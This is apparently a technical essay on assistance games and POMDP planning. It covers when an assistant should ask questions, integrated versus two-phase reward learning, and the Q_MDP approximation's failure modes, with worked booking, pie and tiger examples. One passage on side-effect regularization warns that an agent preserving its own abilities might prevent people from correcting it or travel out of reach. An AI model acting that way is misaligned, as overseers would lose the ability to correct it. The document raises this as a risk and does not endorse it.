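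The gap is already part of the second sum in the Bellman equation, so the designer doesn't need to add a separate bonus for curiosity. In *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell (2020) similarly writes that some desirable behaviours emerge as solutions to assistance POMDPs, without a designer having to program them. Adding a bonus to an exact planner would do harm, because the assistant would sometimes ask questions that burden the user more than the answers help. A bonus can make sense only to compensate for a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead.

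### The Portland task with unlimited questions

Suppose the assistant can ask "Oregon or Maine?" as often as it likes, losing one point each time, and that its mishearings are independent. Each reply of "Oregon" multiplies the odds on Oregon by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each reply of "Maine" divides them by the same number. The assistant's belief therefore depends only on the difference between the two counts, and each reply moves it one step toward Oregon or Maine.

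| "Oregon" replies minus "Maine" replies | Belief in Oregon | Value of booking the likelier city | Value of asking again | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.987 | 9.60 | 8.62 | Book Oregon |
| +1 | 0.930 | 7.89 | 7.97 | Ask |
| 0 (start) | 0.700 | 1.00 | 6.42 | Ask |
| −1 | 0.292 | 1.25 | 6.43 | Ask |
| −2 | 0.068 | 7.97 | 7.99 | Ask |
| −3 | 0.013 | 9.62 | 8.62 | Book Maine |

The optimal policy is to keep asking until the assistant's belief in one of the cities reaches about 0.987. Because the assistant started out leaning towards Oregon, reaching that level takes two more replies of "Oregon" than of "Maine" for Oregon, but three more replies of "Maine" than of "Oregon" for Maine.

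The value at the start can be checked from the policy's average results. The assistant books a ticket to the right city 98.7% of the time, so the booking is worth 30 × 0.987 − 20 = 9.61 points on average. It asks an average of 3.19 questions, each of which subtracts one point, leaving 6.42. If the user wants Maine, the assistant asks 4.1 questions on average and books the wrong ticket 3.1% of the time, compared with 2.8 questions and 0.5% if the user wants Oregon.

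At a belief of 0.93, no single further answer would change the booking. Hearing "Maine" would only return the belief to 0.70, where Oregon is still the better ticket. By the one-answer calculation, the question is worth nothing and the assistant should book. But an assistant that has just fallen back to 0.70 wouldn't book at that point. It would ask more questions, so its position there is worth 6.42 and not the 1 point it would get by booking. The probability of hearing "Oregon" is 0.80, which leads to a booking worth 9.60, and the probability of hearing "Maine" is 0.20. Asking is therefore worth

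0.80 × 9.60 + 0.20 × 6.42 − 1 = 7.97,

compared with 7.89 for booking. On the graph, the line for booking Oregon is straight from 0.70 to 0.987, so an assistant that can see only that line finds no value in the answer. The full value function bends between those beliefs, because it is much higher than the booking line at 0.70.

The advantage is only 0.08 points, and it depends on having several questions left. With three left, asking at 0.93 is worth 7.82 and the assistant should book. With four left, asking is worth 7.91 and is the better choice. The next table shows how the value of the whole task, from the starting belief of 0.70, depends on the number of questions allowed.

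| Questions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1.00 | 4.50 | 5.67 | 6.12 | 6.27 | 6.33 | 6.42 |

Most of the gain comes from the first question. In this task, an assistant that looked only one question ahead at each step would do slightly worse than the optimal one, because it would book at a belief of 0.93 after a single "Oregon". The loss would be larger in tasks where several pieces of evidence are useful together but worthless individually.

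The break-even belief for the optimal assistant is about 0.933, so 0.930 falls just short. In this example, 0.987 is the first belief above the threshold that the assistant can reach. An assistant that began at 0.72 would reach 0.936 after one "Oregon" and book at once. The threshold was 0.82 when only one noisy question was available. It rises with further questions because the assistant can ask again after an unwelcome reply instead of having to book on weak evidence.

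A planner can do all this arithmetic in advance. Kaelbling and colleagues found that if an agent in the tiger problem starts with no idea where the tiger is, it needs only a small controller, which listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The controller never calculates a belief while it runs. The Portland policy is a similar counter with unequal stopping points.

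Less reliable answers can lead to more or fewer questions. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the optimal agent waited until it had heard the tiger five more times on one side than on the other, because opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 100. With the same drop in accuracy, the Portland assistant would book Oregon as soon as it had heard "Oregon" once more than "Maine". Each question would still deduct a point but provide much less information, so the option of asking would raise the assistant's expected reward only from 1 to about 1.27.

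### Combining learning and acting in one plan

In the Portland task, the assistant finishes learning before it books, and many proposals for learning what people want follow the same order. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on the LessWrong forum, describes a naive version that people once considered as a strategy for aligning AI: collect a large record of human behaviour, infer a reward function from it, and train an AI to maximise that function.

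*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares this two-phase approach with assistance. A two-phase system has a learning module, which interacts with the user to estimate the reward function, and an acting module, which maximises expected reward under that estimate. The estimate can be a full probability distribution, so the acting module can represent uncertainty about the reward, but it cannot ask questions, and its plans assume it will learn nothing more. Under assistance, the system makes a single plan that includes both questions and physical actions, and it learns about θ only to serve the user better.

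Shah and colleagues show that two-phase learning is a special case of assistance in which the user's actions only communicate, and all the communication comes before the assistant acts. An optimal assistant without these restrictions can still choose to learn first, so it can't do worse in expectation if its model is correct. How much better it does depends on the task.

In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't ask her while she is at the office. The crust is the same for all three, so the best plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants, and then finish the pie.

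To illustrate the value of this order, suppose Alice will be home in two hours, the crust takes two hours to make, and filling and baking the pie takes one more. The robot gives apple a probability of 0.5, blueberry 0.3 and cherry 0.2. The right pie earns 10 points and the wrong one earns none. Each hour Alice waits after coming home subtracts 2 points, and each question subtracts 1.

| Robot's plan | Expected reward |
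|---|---|
| Bake an apple pie without asking | 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then make the whole pie | 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 |
| Make the crust, ask when Alice arrives, then finish | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |

Making the crust produces no information and no immediate reward. It still has a high value under the Bellman equation because it leads to a state in which Alice's answer will be more useful. To account for this, the robot has to predict, while it is still alone, that it will be able to ask later. A two-phase robot can't make that prediction because its acting module assumes that learning is over.

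Shah and colleagues argued that having the modules take turns, with ten steps of learning, then ten of acting, and so on, doesn't solve this problem. During its turn, the acting module still plans as if no more information were coming, so it starts on an apple pie. The robot can still change the filling if Alice happens to arrive when only the crust is ready, but if she is half an hour late, it will already have added the apples.

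### Asking only what matters, and asking it later

An assistant that plans its own actions can also tell which questions are worth asking. Suppose a household robot instead has a separate learning module that must find out its owner's whole reward function. It might sensibly start by asking what time she likes to have dinner, but later ask what colour she would paint the house and where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Each answer would provide some information about θ. A person wouldn't ask the last question because the situation will almost certainly never arise, but the learning module can't take this into account because only the acting module predicts future situations.

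The assistant can also postpone a question until it becomes relevant. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the owner will have the house painted this year, and that the robot loses 1 point whenever it asks about the colour. If it waits until she decides to paint, it loses 0.2 points on average instead of 1, and she still gets the colour she wants. Even if asking later interrupted her and lost the robot 3 points, waiting would lose only 0.6 points on average. The robot should ask early only if the question is likely to matter and will be much harder to ask later, for example because the owner is about to go abroad.

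People may also give better answers later. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) point out in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training starts, when the person knows least about what information the machine needs. Someone who has watched the robot make a crust can comment on it, whereas at the start she would have had to guess which of her preferences the robot was likely to get wrong.

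The assistant can also use what it learns within the same task. In another kitchen example from Shah and colleagues, a robot starts by putting the dirty dishes in the dishwasher, because this is helpful under almost any goal. It then notices that the user is collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches a mixing bowl. A robot that had to watch a complete demonstration first could help only the next time the user baked. To help this time, the robot needs enough prior knowledge of kitchens to recognise a pie from the first few ingredients.

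Shah and colleagues support these claims with mathematics and small simulated kitchens. They show that an agent that optimally pursues the assistance objective would ask relevant questions at sensible times, if it had the right user model and could solve the planning problem. Their work leaves open whether anyone can build such an agent for a real kitchen.

De Peuter and Kaski (2022) provide evidence on larger tasks in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. Their assistant suggests actions to a decision-maker, who can accept or reject each one. The assistant uses each response to update a joint belief about the person's reward function and the biases that affect their choices. Because the planner counts the future value of what a suggestion will reveal, it may choose advice that different kinds of people would react to differently.

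De Peuter and Kaski tested the assistant in simulation on planning a day trip and managing a shop's inventory. It achieved significantly higher cumulative reward than methods that first learned the reward function and then made all the decisions themselves. The result supports learning during the task, but part of the gain could come from leaving the final decision with the person, who can reject a bad suggestion. A hybrid assistant that could both advise and act did better than one that only advised, although it gave up some of the safety guarantees.

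### Keeping options open for later feedback

The pie crust is useful because all three pies need it. More generally, an assistant that expects to learn the goal later should avoid spoiling its chances of achieving the goals it might turn out to have. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) formalizes this idea with an assistance game in which the user reveals the whole reward function at some later step t. Until then, the assistant must act without learning anything about the goal.

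Let R̄(s) be the reward in state s averaged over the possible goals, and V_θ(s) the value of state s to an assistant that knows the goal is θ. For a given t and a given sequence of states, the assistant's total reward, averaged over the goals, is

Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ Σ b(θ) V_θ(sₜ),

where the first sum runs over the steps before t and the second over the goals. The first part is what the assistant earns while it is still guessing. The second measures how well placed it will be, on average, when it finds out. The optimal policy maximises the expected total of the two.

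If the user never reveals the goal, the assistant can do no better than maximise the average reward. If the assistant has the same chance h of learning the goal at every step, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with a reward of (1 − h) R̄(s) + h Σ b(θ) V_θ(s) and a discount factor of (1 − h)γ. The assistant can solve this MDP without tracking beliefs. This works because the assistant learns nothing about θ until it gets the complete answer, and its actions don't affect when that answer arrives.

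Turner and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, one of which contains a crate that the agent can push into a corner but can't get out again. Suppose that the agent loses 1 point by going around the crate, and that there is a 10% chance the user will later want the crate somewhere else, which would be worth 20 points. The detour saves 2 points on average and loses only 1, so the agent should take it. An agent that maximised only its average reward before the user might want the crate moved would push it into the corner. Turner and colleagues give everyday examples, such as a driver without a passenger who waits where they could quickly pick up several likely customers.

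They also warn against taking this as a general instruction to preserve the agent's own abilities. An agent in a shared world might preserve its ability to act by preventing people from correcting it, or by travelling too far away for anyone to reach it. Their theorem doesn't cover this danger, because in their game the user's message always arrives, at a time that doesn't depend on what the agent does. In a model where the agent can affect whether the message arrives, losing it leaves the agent worse off, because the agent must go on guessing. Whether this is enough to keep the agent within reach depends on the rest of the model.

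### The case for learning the goal first

The two-phase approach loses nothing in some tasks. For example, the Portland assistant's optimal policy is to ask several questions and then book, and it never has to alternate between learning and acting because it can do no useful work before the booking and can't ask questions afterward. The learning module still needs the rewards as input to stop at the right time.

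In the pie example, the two-phase robot does badly only because Alice is out of reach. Suppose it could phone her at the office before starting, with a penalty of c points for the call. It would then make the right pie straight away and have it ready an hour after she came home, for a total of 10 − c − 2 = 8 − c. The integrated plan is worth 7. If the penalty is 1 point, the same as for asking her at home, the two plans are equally good. If the call interrupts a meeting and the penalty is 4, the integrated plan is better by 3 points. Turner and colleagues' model has the same limiting case, because if the user reveals the goal at the start, the assistant has no period of uncertainty to plan for.

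A designer can also get some of the benefits more simply, by adding rules. A two-phase robot with a rule to make the crust before asking would match the integrated plan, and one that asked only about tasks on its current list would never ask about Martians. Such rules work well for a robot that only bakes pies, but they help a general assistant less, because someone would have to anticipate the shared steps and relevant questions for every task it might be given.

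A separate learning phase is easier to inspect because it ends with an explicit estimate of the user's goal, which an engineer can examine, test on new cases and correct before the machine acts. An integrated assistant acts while its estimate is still changing, so a mistake can have consequences before anyone notices it. The difference is smaller if the integrated planner keeps an explicit belief, which an engineer can read at any step, than if it is a neural network trained to behave well, which may have no belief in readable form.

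An integrated plan also depends on more predictions. The robot that makes the crust first relies on Alice to come home on time and to know which pie she wants. If she comes home three hours late, it loses little, because it can leave the crust in the fridge. In other tasks, the half-finished work might be useless without the expected answer.

The strongest practical argument for two phases is that the integrated problem is hard to solve. Laidlaw and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, partly because larger ones involve intractable decision problems. The theory of learning to play them is also new. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they call the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, in which the human sees a hidden state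 of the world and the assistant sees only the human's actions. They measure how far the assistant falls short of the best joint policy the pair could have chosen in hindsight.

Shah and colleagues' argument concerns how the finished assistant behaves and doesn't require a particular training method. Developers can collect human feedback in a separate phase and use it to train an assistant that asks questions during a task, as long as the people giving feedback reward it for asking. In the pie example, they would have to rate the robot that makes the crust and waits higher than the one that has an apple pie nearly ready when Alice walks in.

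## The Q_MDP approximation and what it ignores

Planning exactly over beliefs takes a lot of computation because the assistant has to work out what it would do at every belief its future observations might lead to. Q_MDP avoids this by having the assistant plan as if it will learn the user's goal immediately after its next action. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced the method. It is still one of the most common shortcuts for POMDPs, though people often describe its well-known faults wrongly.

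### How to compute it

The first step happens before the task begins, and the others repeat while it runs.

1. For each possible goal θ, suppose that the assistant knows θ. The task is then an ordinary MDP. Solve it and store the Q-value Q_θ(s, a) of every action a in every visible state s.
2. Keep the belief b up to date with Bayes' rule.
3. Score each action by its average Q-value, Q_MDP(s, b, a) = Σ b(θ) Q_θ(s, a), summed over the goals.
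4. Take the action with the highest score, observe what happens, and go back to step 2.

In the Portland task, the calculation fits in a small table.

| Action | Q-value if the goal is Oregon | Q-value if the goal is Maine | Q_MDP score at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book Oregon | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Book Maine | −20 | 10 | −11 |
| Ask | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Asking has the same Q-value under both goals, so its score is 9 at every belief.

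The method takes little computation. With fixed goals, the MDPs in step 1 are separate problems, so doubling the number of goals doubles the work. The resulting value function has at most one straight line per action, or three for the Portland task, however many questions the assistant may ask. At every update, the number of lines an exact planner needs may grow exponentially with the number of possible observations.

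Q_MDP is cheap partly because it leaves out the reliability of the answers. The assistant uses the probability of mishearing when it updates its belief in step 2, but that probability appears nowhere in the scores. Asking would score 9 if the assistant heard correctly 99% of the time, and it would also score 9 if the assistant heard nothing but static. (If the user does part of the task, the user model still affects the Q-values, because the user's actions change the world.)

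### Exchanging the maximum and the average

Q_MDP changes only the last term of the Bellman equation, γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b_o), where b_o is the belief after observation o. At b_o the assistant must choose one plan for all the goals it still considers possible, so V(b_o) is the highest average value over those goals that any single plan can achieve. Q_MDP instead chooses the best plan for each goal separately and then averages the values of those plans. It replaces V(b_o) with Σ b_o(θ) V_θ, where V_θ is the value of the best plan for an assistant that knows the goal is θ.

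The reversal can only raise the result, because a plan's expected reward at b_o is an average of its rewards under each goal, and no plan's reward under goal θ exceeds V_θ. At a belief of 0.7, for example, the best single booking has an expected reward of 1, while the best booking for each goal has a reward of 10 when that is the user's goal.

After the exchange, the observations drop out. The average of the possible new beliefs equals the current belief, so Σ P(o | b, a) b_o(θ) = b(θ), and the last term becomes γ Σ b(θ) V_θ. Adding the immediate reward gives

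Σ b(θ) [R(θ, a) + γ V_θ] = Σ b(θ) Q_θ(a),

which is the Q_MDP score. The score of every action is therefore at least as high as its true value.

Q_MDP can rank actions wrongly because it overestimates some more than others. The error depends on how much the assistant still has to decide after acting. Booking ends the task, so its score of 1 is exact. Asking leaves the booking still to be made, and Q_MDP assumes the assistant will then know the user's goal, so it scores asking at 9 when the true value is 6.42. This biases the method towards actions that delay a commitment, whether or not the assistant learns anything from them.

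### Where Q_MDP stands among other bounds

Several other approximations differ from the exact calculation only in where the maximum goes. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, put them in order by proving that each one's estimate is at least as high as the one before it:

no observations ≤ exact ≤ fast informed bound ≤ Q_MDP ≤ MDP approximation.

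The low estimate of a belief's value assumes that the planner will never observe anything. The high estimate, the MDP approximation, assumes that the planner knows the hidden state before its first action, which gives a value of Σ b(θ) V_θ. Q_MDP is slightly less optimistic because it assumes that the planner must choose one action before learning the hidden state.

Hauskrecht's own contribution, the fast informed bound, lies between Q_MDP and the exact value. For a hidden state x, which can change at each step, its scores satisfy

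Q_FIB(x, a) = R(x, a) + γ Σ_o max over a′ of Σ_x′ P(x′, o | x, a) Q_FIB(x′, a′).

Here the planner chooses its next action a′ separately for each observation o and each old state x, but it must use the same a′ for every possible new state x′. In effect, it learns the previous hidden state but not the current one. Q_MDP moves the maximum inside the last sum, so the planner also learns x′. The final FIB score is again an average over the belief, Σ b(x) Q_FIB(x, a).

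The standard tiger problem, which restarts with a new tiger whenever the agent opens a door, shows how far apart these bounds can be. The values in the table assume a discount factor of 0.75 and an agent with no idea where the tiger is.

| Assumption about what the planner will know | Tiger problem, belief 0.5 | Portland task, belief 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more than it knows now | −4.0 | 1.00 |
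| What its observations tell it (exact) | 1.9 | 6.42 |
| The hidden state one step late (fast informed bound) | 14.9 | 9.00 |
| The hidden state after the next action (Q_MDP) | 29.0 | 9.00 |
| The hidden state already (MDP approximation) | 40.0 | 10.00 |

In the tiger problem, Q_MDP assumes that the agent will listen once and then know where every future tiger is. The fast informed bound assumes that the agent must listen once for each new tiger and will then be certain of its location. Both are far too optimistic, but the fast informed bound's error is less than half of Q_MDP's.

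The two bounds are equal in the Portland task, as they are whenever the goal is fixed and the assistant can see everything else, because learning what a fixed goal was one step ago also reveals what it is now. The fast informed bound therefore improves on the Q_MDP bound when a robot is unsure of its own position or a user may change their mind, but not in a hidden-goal MDP, where the goal is fixed.

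Hauskrecht compared the methods on a simulated navigation problem in a 20-room maze, which the exact algorithms he tried could not solve. The robot drifted off course in 30% of its moves and could use unreliable sensors to check for walls. The fast informed bound was the tightest of the three upper bounds and led to the best control on average, although it took longer to compute. He also tried two ways of choosing actions from the Q_MDP scores. One takes the action with the highest score, and the other looks one step ahead and uses the scores to value each belief that an action might lead to. Looking ahead tended to control the robot better but made it slower to react. He warned against generalising from one maze and stressed that no theorem guarantees that a tighter bound leads to better decisions.

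### Shortcuts that act on a single goal

Q_MDP is easy to confuse with two simpler methods. One is to act as if the most likely goal were certain. The other is to draw a goal at random from the assistant's belief and do whatever is best for that goal. At a belief of 0.7, the first method books Oregon, which is worth 1. The second books Maine 30% of the time and earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−11) = −2.6 on average.

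Neither of these assistants can ever ask about the destination, because asking is not the best action for an assistant that knows the goal. Kaelbling and colleagues rejected acting on the most likely state as a general approach for a similar reason. An agent has to account for how uncertain it is, because a lost robot may need to stop and ask for directions or look for a landmark.

An assistant using Q_MDP, by contrast, can choose an action that is second-best under every goal. Suppose the user is unreachable, the assistant must buy something now, and the airline sells a voucher good for either city and worth 6 points to the user. Under each goal, the voucher is worse than the right ticket, so an assistant using either of the simpler methods would not buy it. The voucher's Q_MDP score, which is an average over the goals, is 6, against 1 for a ticket to Oregon, so an assistant using Q_MDP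 buys the voucher. The same averaging explains why such an assistant sometimes asks questions.

Authors use the term "hindsight optimization" for different things. In planning with random outcomes, it usually means fixing in advance how every chance event will turn out, solving each resulting problem as if the planner knew those outcomes, and averaging the Q-values of the first action. If only the goal is uncertain, this is the same calculation as Q_MDP. If actions also have random results, it is more optimistic than Q_MDP, because the planner foresees those results too. Arora and colleagues instead describe hindsight optimization as assuming that the uncertainty cannot change, and Q_MDP as assuming that it will vanish after the next action, yet they give both methods the same formula for choosing an action. A planner that expected to learn nothing would choose differently. In the Portland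 task, it would value asking at −1 + 1 = 0 and book Oregon at once.

### Why an assistant using Q_MDP may still ask

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey of the field, describes Q_MDP as not well suited to problems that require explicit information gathering. This is more careful than the common summary that Q_MDP never gathers information, which Hauskrecht had already corrected in a footnote. He credited Littman and colleagues with the observation that the method never chooses investigative actions "in some instances", and added that this isn't true in general. Q_MDP may choose them even when an agent that could see the hidden state never would.

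In the Portland task, for example, asking scores 9 and booking Oregon scores 1, so the assistant asks. But the score for asking would be the same if the user never answered. The assistant asks because booking now is a gamble, and because Q_MDP assumes it will know the goal by its next decision whatever it does now. Asking is the way to reach that decision with the smallest penalty.

The Q_MDP assistant happens to behave optimally here. Q_MDP assumes perfect knowledge after one question, so the assistant asks until its belief in one city exceeds 0.967, the threshold for a single question with a perfect answer. The optimal threshold is about 0.933, but no belief that the assistant can reach from its starting belief of 0.70 lies between the two thresholds for either city, so it asks and books exactly when the optimal assistant does. If it had started at 0.72, it would have asked again after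 one reply of "Oregon", where the optimal assistant books, and lost about 0.05 points on average.

The mistake lowers the reward more when answers are less reliable. If the assistant hears correctly only 65% of the time, the optimal policy still earns 1.27 points on average. An assistant using Q_MDP keeps its threshold of 0.967, which does not depend on the quality of the answers. To reach it, the assistant needs five more replies of "Oregon" than of "Maine", or seven more of "Maine" than of "Oregon". It asks about 18 questions on average and books the right ticket 98% of the time, but its expected reward is −8.4, which is worse than if it had guessed.

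If the answers are pure noise, the assistant never stops asking, because each reply leaves its belief at 0.70 and so asking still scores 9. An exact planner would see that the question is worthless and book Oregon.

The opposite failure occurs when another action loses fewer points than asking. Suppose that the assistant can also wait, which loses 0.1 points and reveals nothing. An assistant that knew the goal would lose 0.1 by waiting and then book correctly, so waiting has a Q-value of 9.9 under both goals and beats asking at every belief. At 0.70, the assistant waits. Its belief doesn't change, so it keeps waiting forever, always expecting to know the goal at the next step. This happens even with a discount factor of 0.99, where waiting scores 9.8, asking 8.9 and booking Oregon still 1. The assistant's total discounted reward for waiting forever is then −10.

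One-step lookahead, which helped in Hauskrecht's maze, doesn't help here either. After one reply the belief is 0.93 or 0.29, and in both cases the highest Q_MDP score is still 9.9, for waiting. With lookahead, asking therefore scores −1 + 9.9 = 8.9 and waiting scores −0.1 + 9.9 = 9.8.

This matters in practice because most assistants have the option of doing nothing, as the assistant in Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal MDP normally does. Waiting is harmless if the user is likely to keep working, because their behaviour will reveal the goal. But if the user is waiting for the assistant, both can get stuck waiting.

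A designer could remove the wait action, or penalize waiting more than asking, and the Portland assistant would ask again. But any irrelevant action with a low enough penalty would cause the same problem. If the assistant could ask about the weather in the user's home town for a penalty of 0.9, that question would score 9.1, and the assistant would ask it repeatedly and never mention Oregon or Maine.

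### When a question can never win

These failures have a common condition. Let q be a question. If some other action a satisfies

Q_θ(a) ≥ Q_θ(q) for every goal θ,

then a scores at least as high as q at every belief, because an average with fixed weights cannot reverse an inequality that holds for every term. If the inequality is strict for every goal, the assistant never asks q, however uncertain it is and however much the answer would help. If the two are equal under some goals, they may tie at some beliefs, and the assistant's rule for breaking ties decides. The wait action meets this condition in the Portland task, since 9.9 exceeds 9 under both goals. Without it, no action does, because each booking is far worse than asking under one of the goals.

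Two actions can also together keep Q_MDP from ever asking a question, even if neither is better than asking in every state. Suppose that listening loses 51 points in Arora and colleagues' milder version of the tiger problem, so that its Q-value is 49 wherever the tiger is. Opening a given door is worth 100 or 0, depending on where the tiger is, so neither door is better than listening in both cases. But choosing a door by coin toss is worth 50 on average in both cases, so at every belief at least one door must score 50 or more. The agent therefore never listens, which is the right choice in this example.

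The coin toss leads to an exact test. A question scores strictly highest at some belief if and only if no random mixture of the other actions does at least as well under every goal. The "only if" direction follows from the argument about averages, and the "if" direction from the minimax theorem for two-player games. A designer can run the test before the assistant acts, because it needs only the Q-values from step 1. They can compare single actions by reading the table, but need a small linear program to check the mixtures.

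Passing the test shows only that the assistant would ask the question at some belief. Neither passing nor failing shows whether the question is useful, because the test, like the scores, doesn't depend on how reliable the answers are. The pure-noise question passes, for example.

### Does the agent listen for the tiger?

Arora and colleagues argue that solvers like Q_MDP and hindsight optimization can fail catastrophically, and use the milder tiger problem as their main demonstration. They conclude that an agent using either one will never listen, so it has only an even chance of opening the safe door.

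The Q_MDP formula itself gives a different result. It scores each action by its average Q-value over the two possible positions of the tiger. Opening a given door is worth 100 in one case and 0 in the other, which averages 50. Listening is worth −1 + 100 = 99 in both cases. The agent therefore listens, learns where the tiger is, and opens the safe door. Its total is 99, the highest expected total possible in this problem.

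Arora and colleagues write that the formula returns one of the doors, with a value of 100, but no single action has that value. The MDP approximation gives 100 as the value of the whole problem by averaging the best reward for each position of the tiger, and each position has a different best door.

The error lies in their general premise that planners built on MDP solvers take only actions that belong to an optimal MDP policy. An agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen, so on this premise an agent that doesn't know never listens either. The premise holds for an agent that acts as if the most likely state, or one drawn at random, were the true one, and for a program trained to copy the actions of a demonstrator who can see the tiger. It also fits Arora and colleagues' verbal description of hindsight optimization. If the agent believed that its uncertainty could never change,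 listening would be worth −1 + 50 = 49 and opening a door would be worth 50, so it would open a door. The premise doesn't hold for Q_MDP, which chooses the action with the best average value and may therefore choose one that isn't the best in any single state.

Q_MDP does even better in the standard tiger problem, in which listening is unreliable and opening the wrong door loses 100 points. With a discount factor of 0.75, listening scores 29 and opening a door scores −15 when the agent has no idea where the tiger is. Both scores include the same 30 points for a future in which the agent always knows where the tiger is, so only the immediate rewards differ. Listening loses 1 point, and opening the door more likely to be safe earns 110p − 100 on average, where p is the probability that it is safe, so the agent listens until p exceeds 0.90. Kaelbling and colleagues found the same threshold for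 an agent with only one action left, whose choice also depends only on immediate rewards.

One sound raises the belief that the tiger is on that side from 0.50 to 0.85, and a second sound from the same side raises it to 0.97. An agent using Q_MDP therefore opens a door when it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which is the optimal rule.

This success also depends on the problem's parameters. When listening is only 65% accurate, the optimal agent waits until it has heard five more sounds from one side than the other, but an agent using Q_MDP opens a door at a lead of four, when its belief is 0.92. It opens too early because it expects to know where the next tiger is, and so ignores that opening a door makes what it has learned useless. With a discount factor of 0.75, this lowers its expected reward from about −3.57 to −3.68. If the Q_MDP agent in either version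 could stand still without penalty, standing still would score higher than listening wherever the tiger was, and the agent would never listen.

### What remains of the theorem

Arora and colleagues also consider what they call informative actions, which only produce an observation and which no agent that knew the hidden state would choose. They prove that if the value of the information is at least the cost of the action, these solvers fall short of the optimum by at least the difference.

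As written, the theorem does not guarantee any shortfall, because it measures the value of the information against the value of the optimal plan at the current belief, and that plan may already include the informative action. In the milder tiger problem, the optimal plan is worth 99 because it begins by listening. An agent that had already heard the tiger would expect 100, so by this measure the information is worth 1 point. Listening also costs 1 point, so the difference is zero. In general, the optimal plan is at least as good as taking the informative action first, so the information can never be worth more than the action costs.

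A corrected version compares the optimal plan with the best plan that never uses the informative action. A planner that cannot take that action loses at least the difference, which is 99 − 50 = 49 points in the milder tiger problem. This bound holds for planners that act on a single goal. To apply it to Q_MDP, we must first show that Q_MDP won't take the action, and the comparison of Q-values in the previous section can settle that.

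The second example passes this check. A drone starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid and has to find a car, which is equally likely to be in any of the other eight cells. Each move loses 1 point, except that entering the car's cell for the first time earns 100. The drone can also go up and see the whole grid, which loses 2 points. The task ends when the drone returns to the middle or has lost more than 5 points. The optimal plan is to go up first and then fly straight to the car, which earns 96 points on average.

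Going up also scores 96 under Q_MDP, but flying north scores 96.5. Although the margin is small, no other belief would make the drone go up either, except by a tie. Going up has a Q-value of 97 if the car is in one of the four cells next to the middle and 95 if it is in a corner. A coin toss between flying north and flying south averages 97 and 96 in the same cases, so it is at least as good as going up wherever the car is. Neither direction alone is as good as going up in every case, but under any belief at least one of them scores as high as the coin toss, and therefore at least as high as going up.

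The drone then searches one cell at a time. If it reapplies the formula at every step, it flies around the edge of the grid, reaches at most six of the eight cells before its budget runs out, and earns about 71 points on average. Arora and colleagues give a figure of about 34. Both figures are much worse than the score of a drone that goes up first.

Arora and colleagues recommend looking for informative actions before choosing a solver, because a designer can spot them without solving the POMDP. This advice is still useful, but finding such an action is only a good reason to check the Q-values. It doesn't rule out Q_MDP, as both tiger problems show. If the check fails and the information matters, the designer needs a planner that assigns some value to information. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) describes one such method, which estimates the cost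 of long sequences of information-gathering actions and takes more computation than Q_MDP.

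## Where Q_MDP is good enough

Q_MDP assumes that the assistant will know the user's goal after its next action. In some tasks this is nearly true, and in others the error does little harm. In one version of the Portland task, where waiting lost 0.1 points and revealed nothing, the assistant waited forever. Suppose instead that the user keeps browsing while the assistant waits, and that each page they open independently points to the right city 85% of the time. The assistant now waits until it gives one city a probability above 0.9967, then books. This takes three more clues for Oregon than for Maine, or four more for Maine than for Oregon.

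This policy is optimal and earns 9.46 points on average, compared with 6.42 when the assistant has to ask for every clue. The Q_MDP scores are the same as before, but evidence now arrives without the assistant's effort. If every action brings the same evidence, learning is no reason to prefer one action to another, so a method that ignores learning loses little. Q_MDP can still wait too long before committing, because it treats the next clue as conclusive.

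### Users who steer the whole time

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot work on a task at the same time, often by controlling the same machine. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied Q_MDP to a robot arm that picks up objects. The user steers the arm with joysticks, and the robot adds its own movements without knowing which object the user wants. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to feeding and to a robot that works beside the user.

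The usual alternative is to predict the goal first and help only once the prediction is confident. On a crowded table, this "predict-then-act" robot may not know which object the user wants until the hand has nearly reached it. A robot that averages over the goals can start helping at once, for example by moving towards the whole group of objects. It repeats three steps, 50 times a second:

1. It reads the user's joystick input u and updates its belief. The likelihood of u if the user wants object g is exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u)). Here x is the position of the hand, V_g(x) is the lowest cost of reaching g from x, and Q_g(x, u) is the cost if the user makes input u first. An input that adds one unit of needless cost is therefore about 0.37 times as likely as a perfect one.
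2. It averages the remaining cost of each possible movement over the objects, weighted by its belief. This average is the Q_MDP score, with costs instead of rewards.
3. It moves the hand in the direction that lowers the average cost fastest.

Suppose two cups stand ahead of the hand, one on the left and one on the right, and each is equally likely to be the user's goal. The sideways pulls toward them cancel, so the robot moves straight forward, which helps with either cup. Once the hand is directly between the cups, no movement helps with both, and the robot stops until the user pushes one way. Because the user is steering, that push comes soon. If the user were waiting for the robot to act, the robot would stay stuck.

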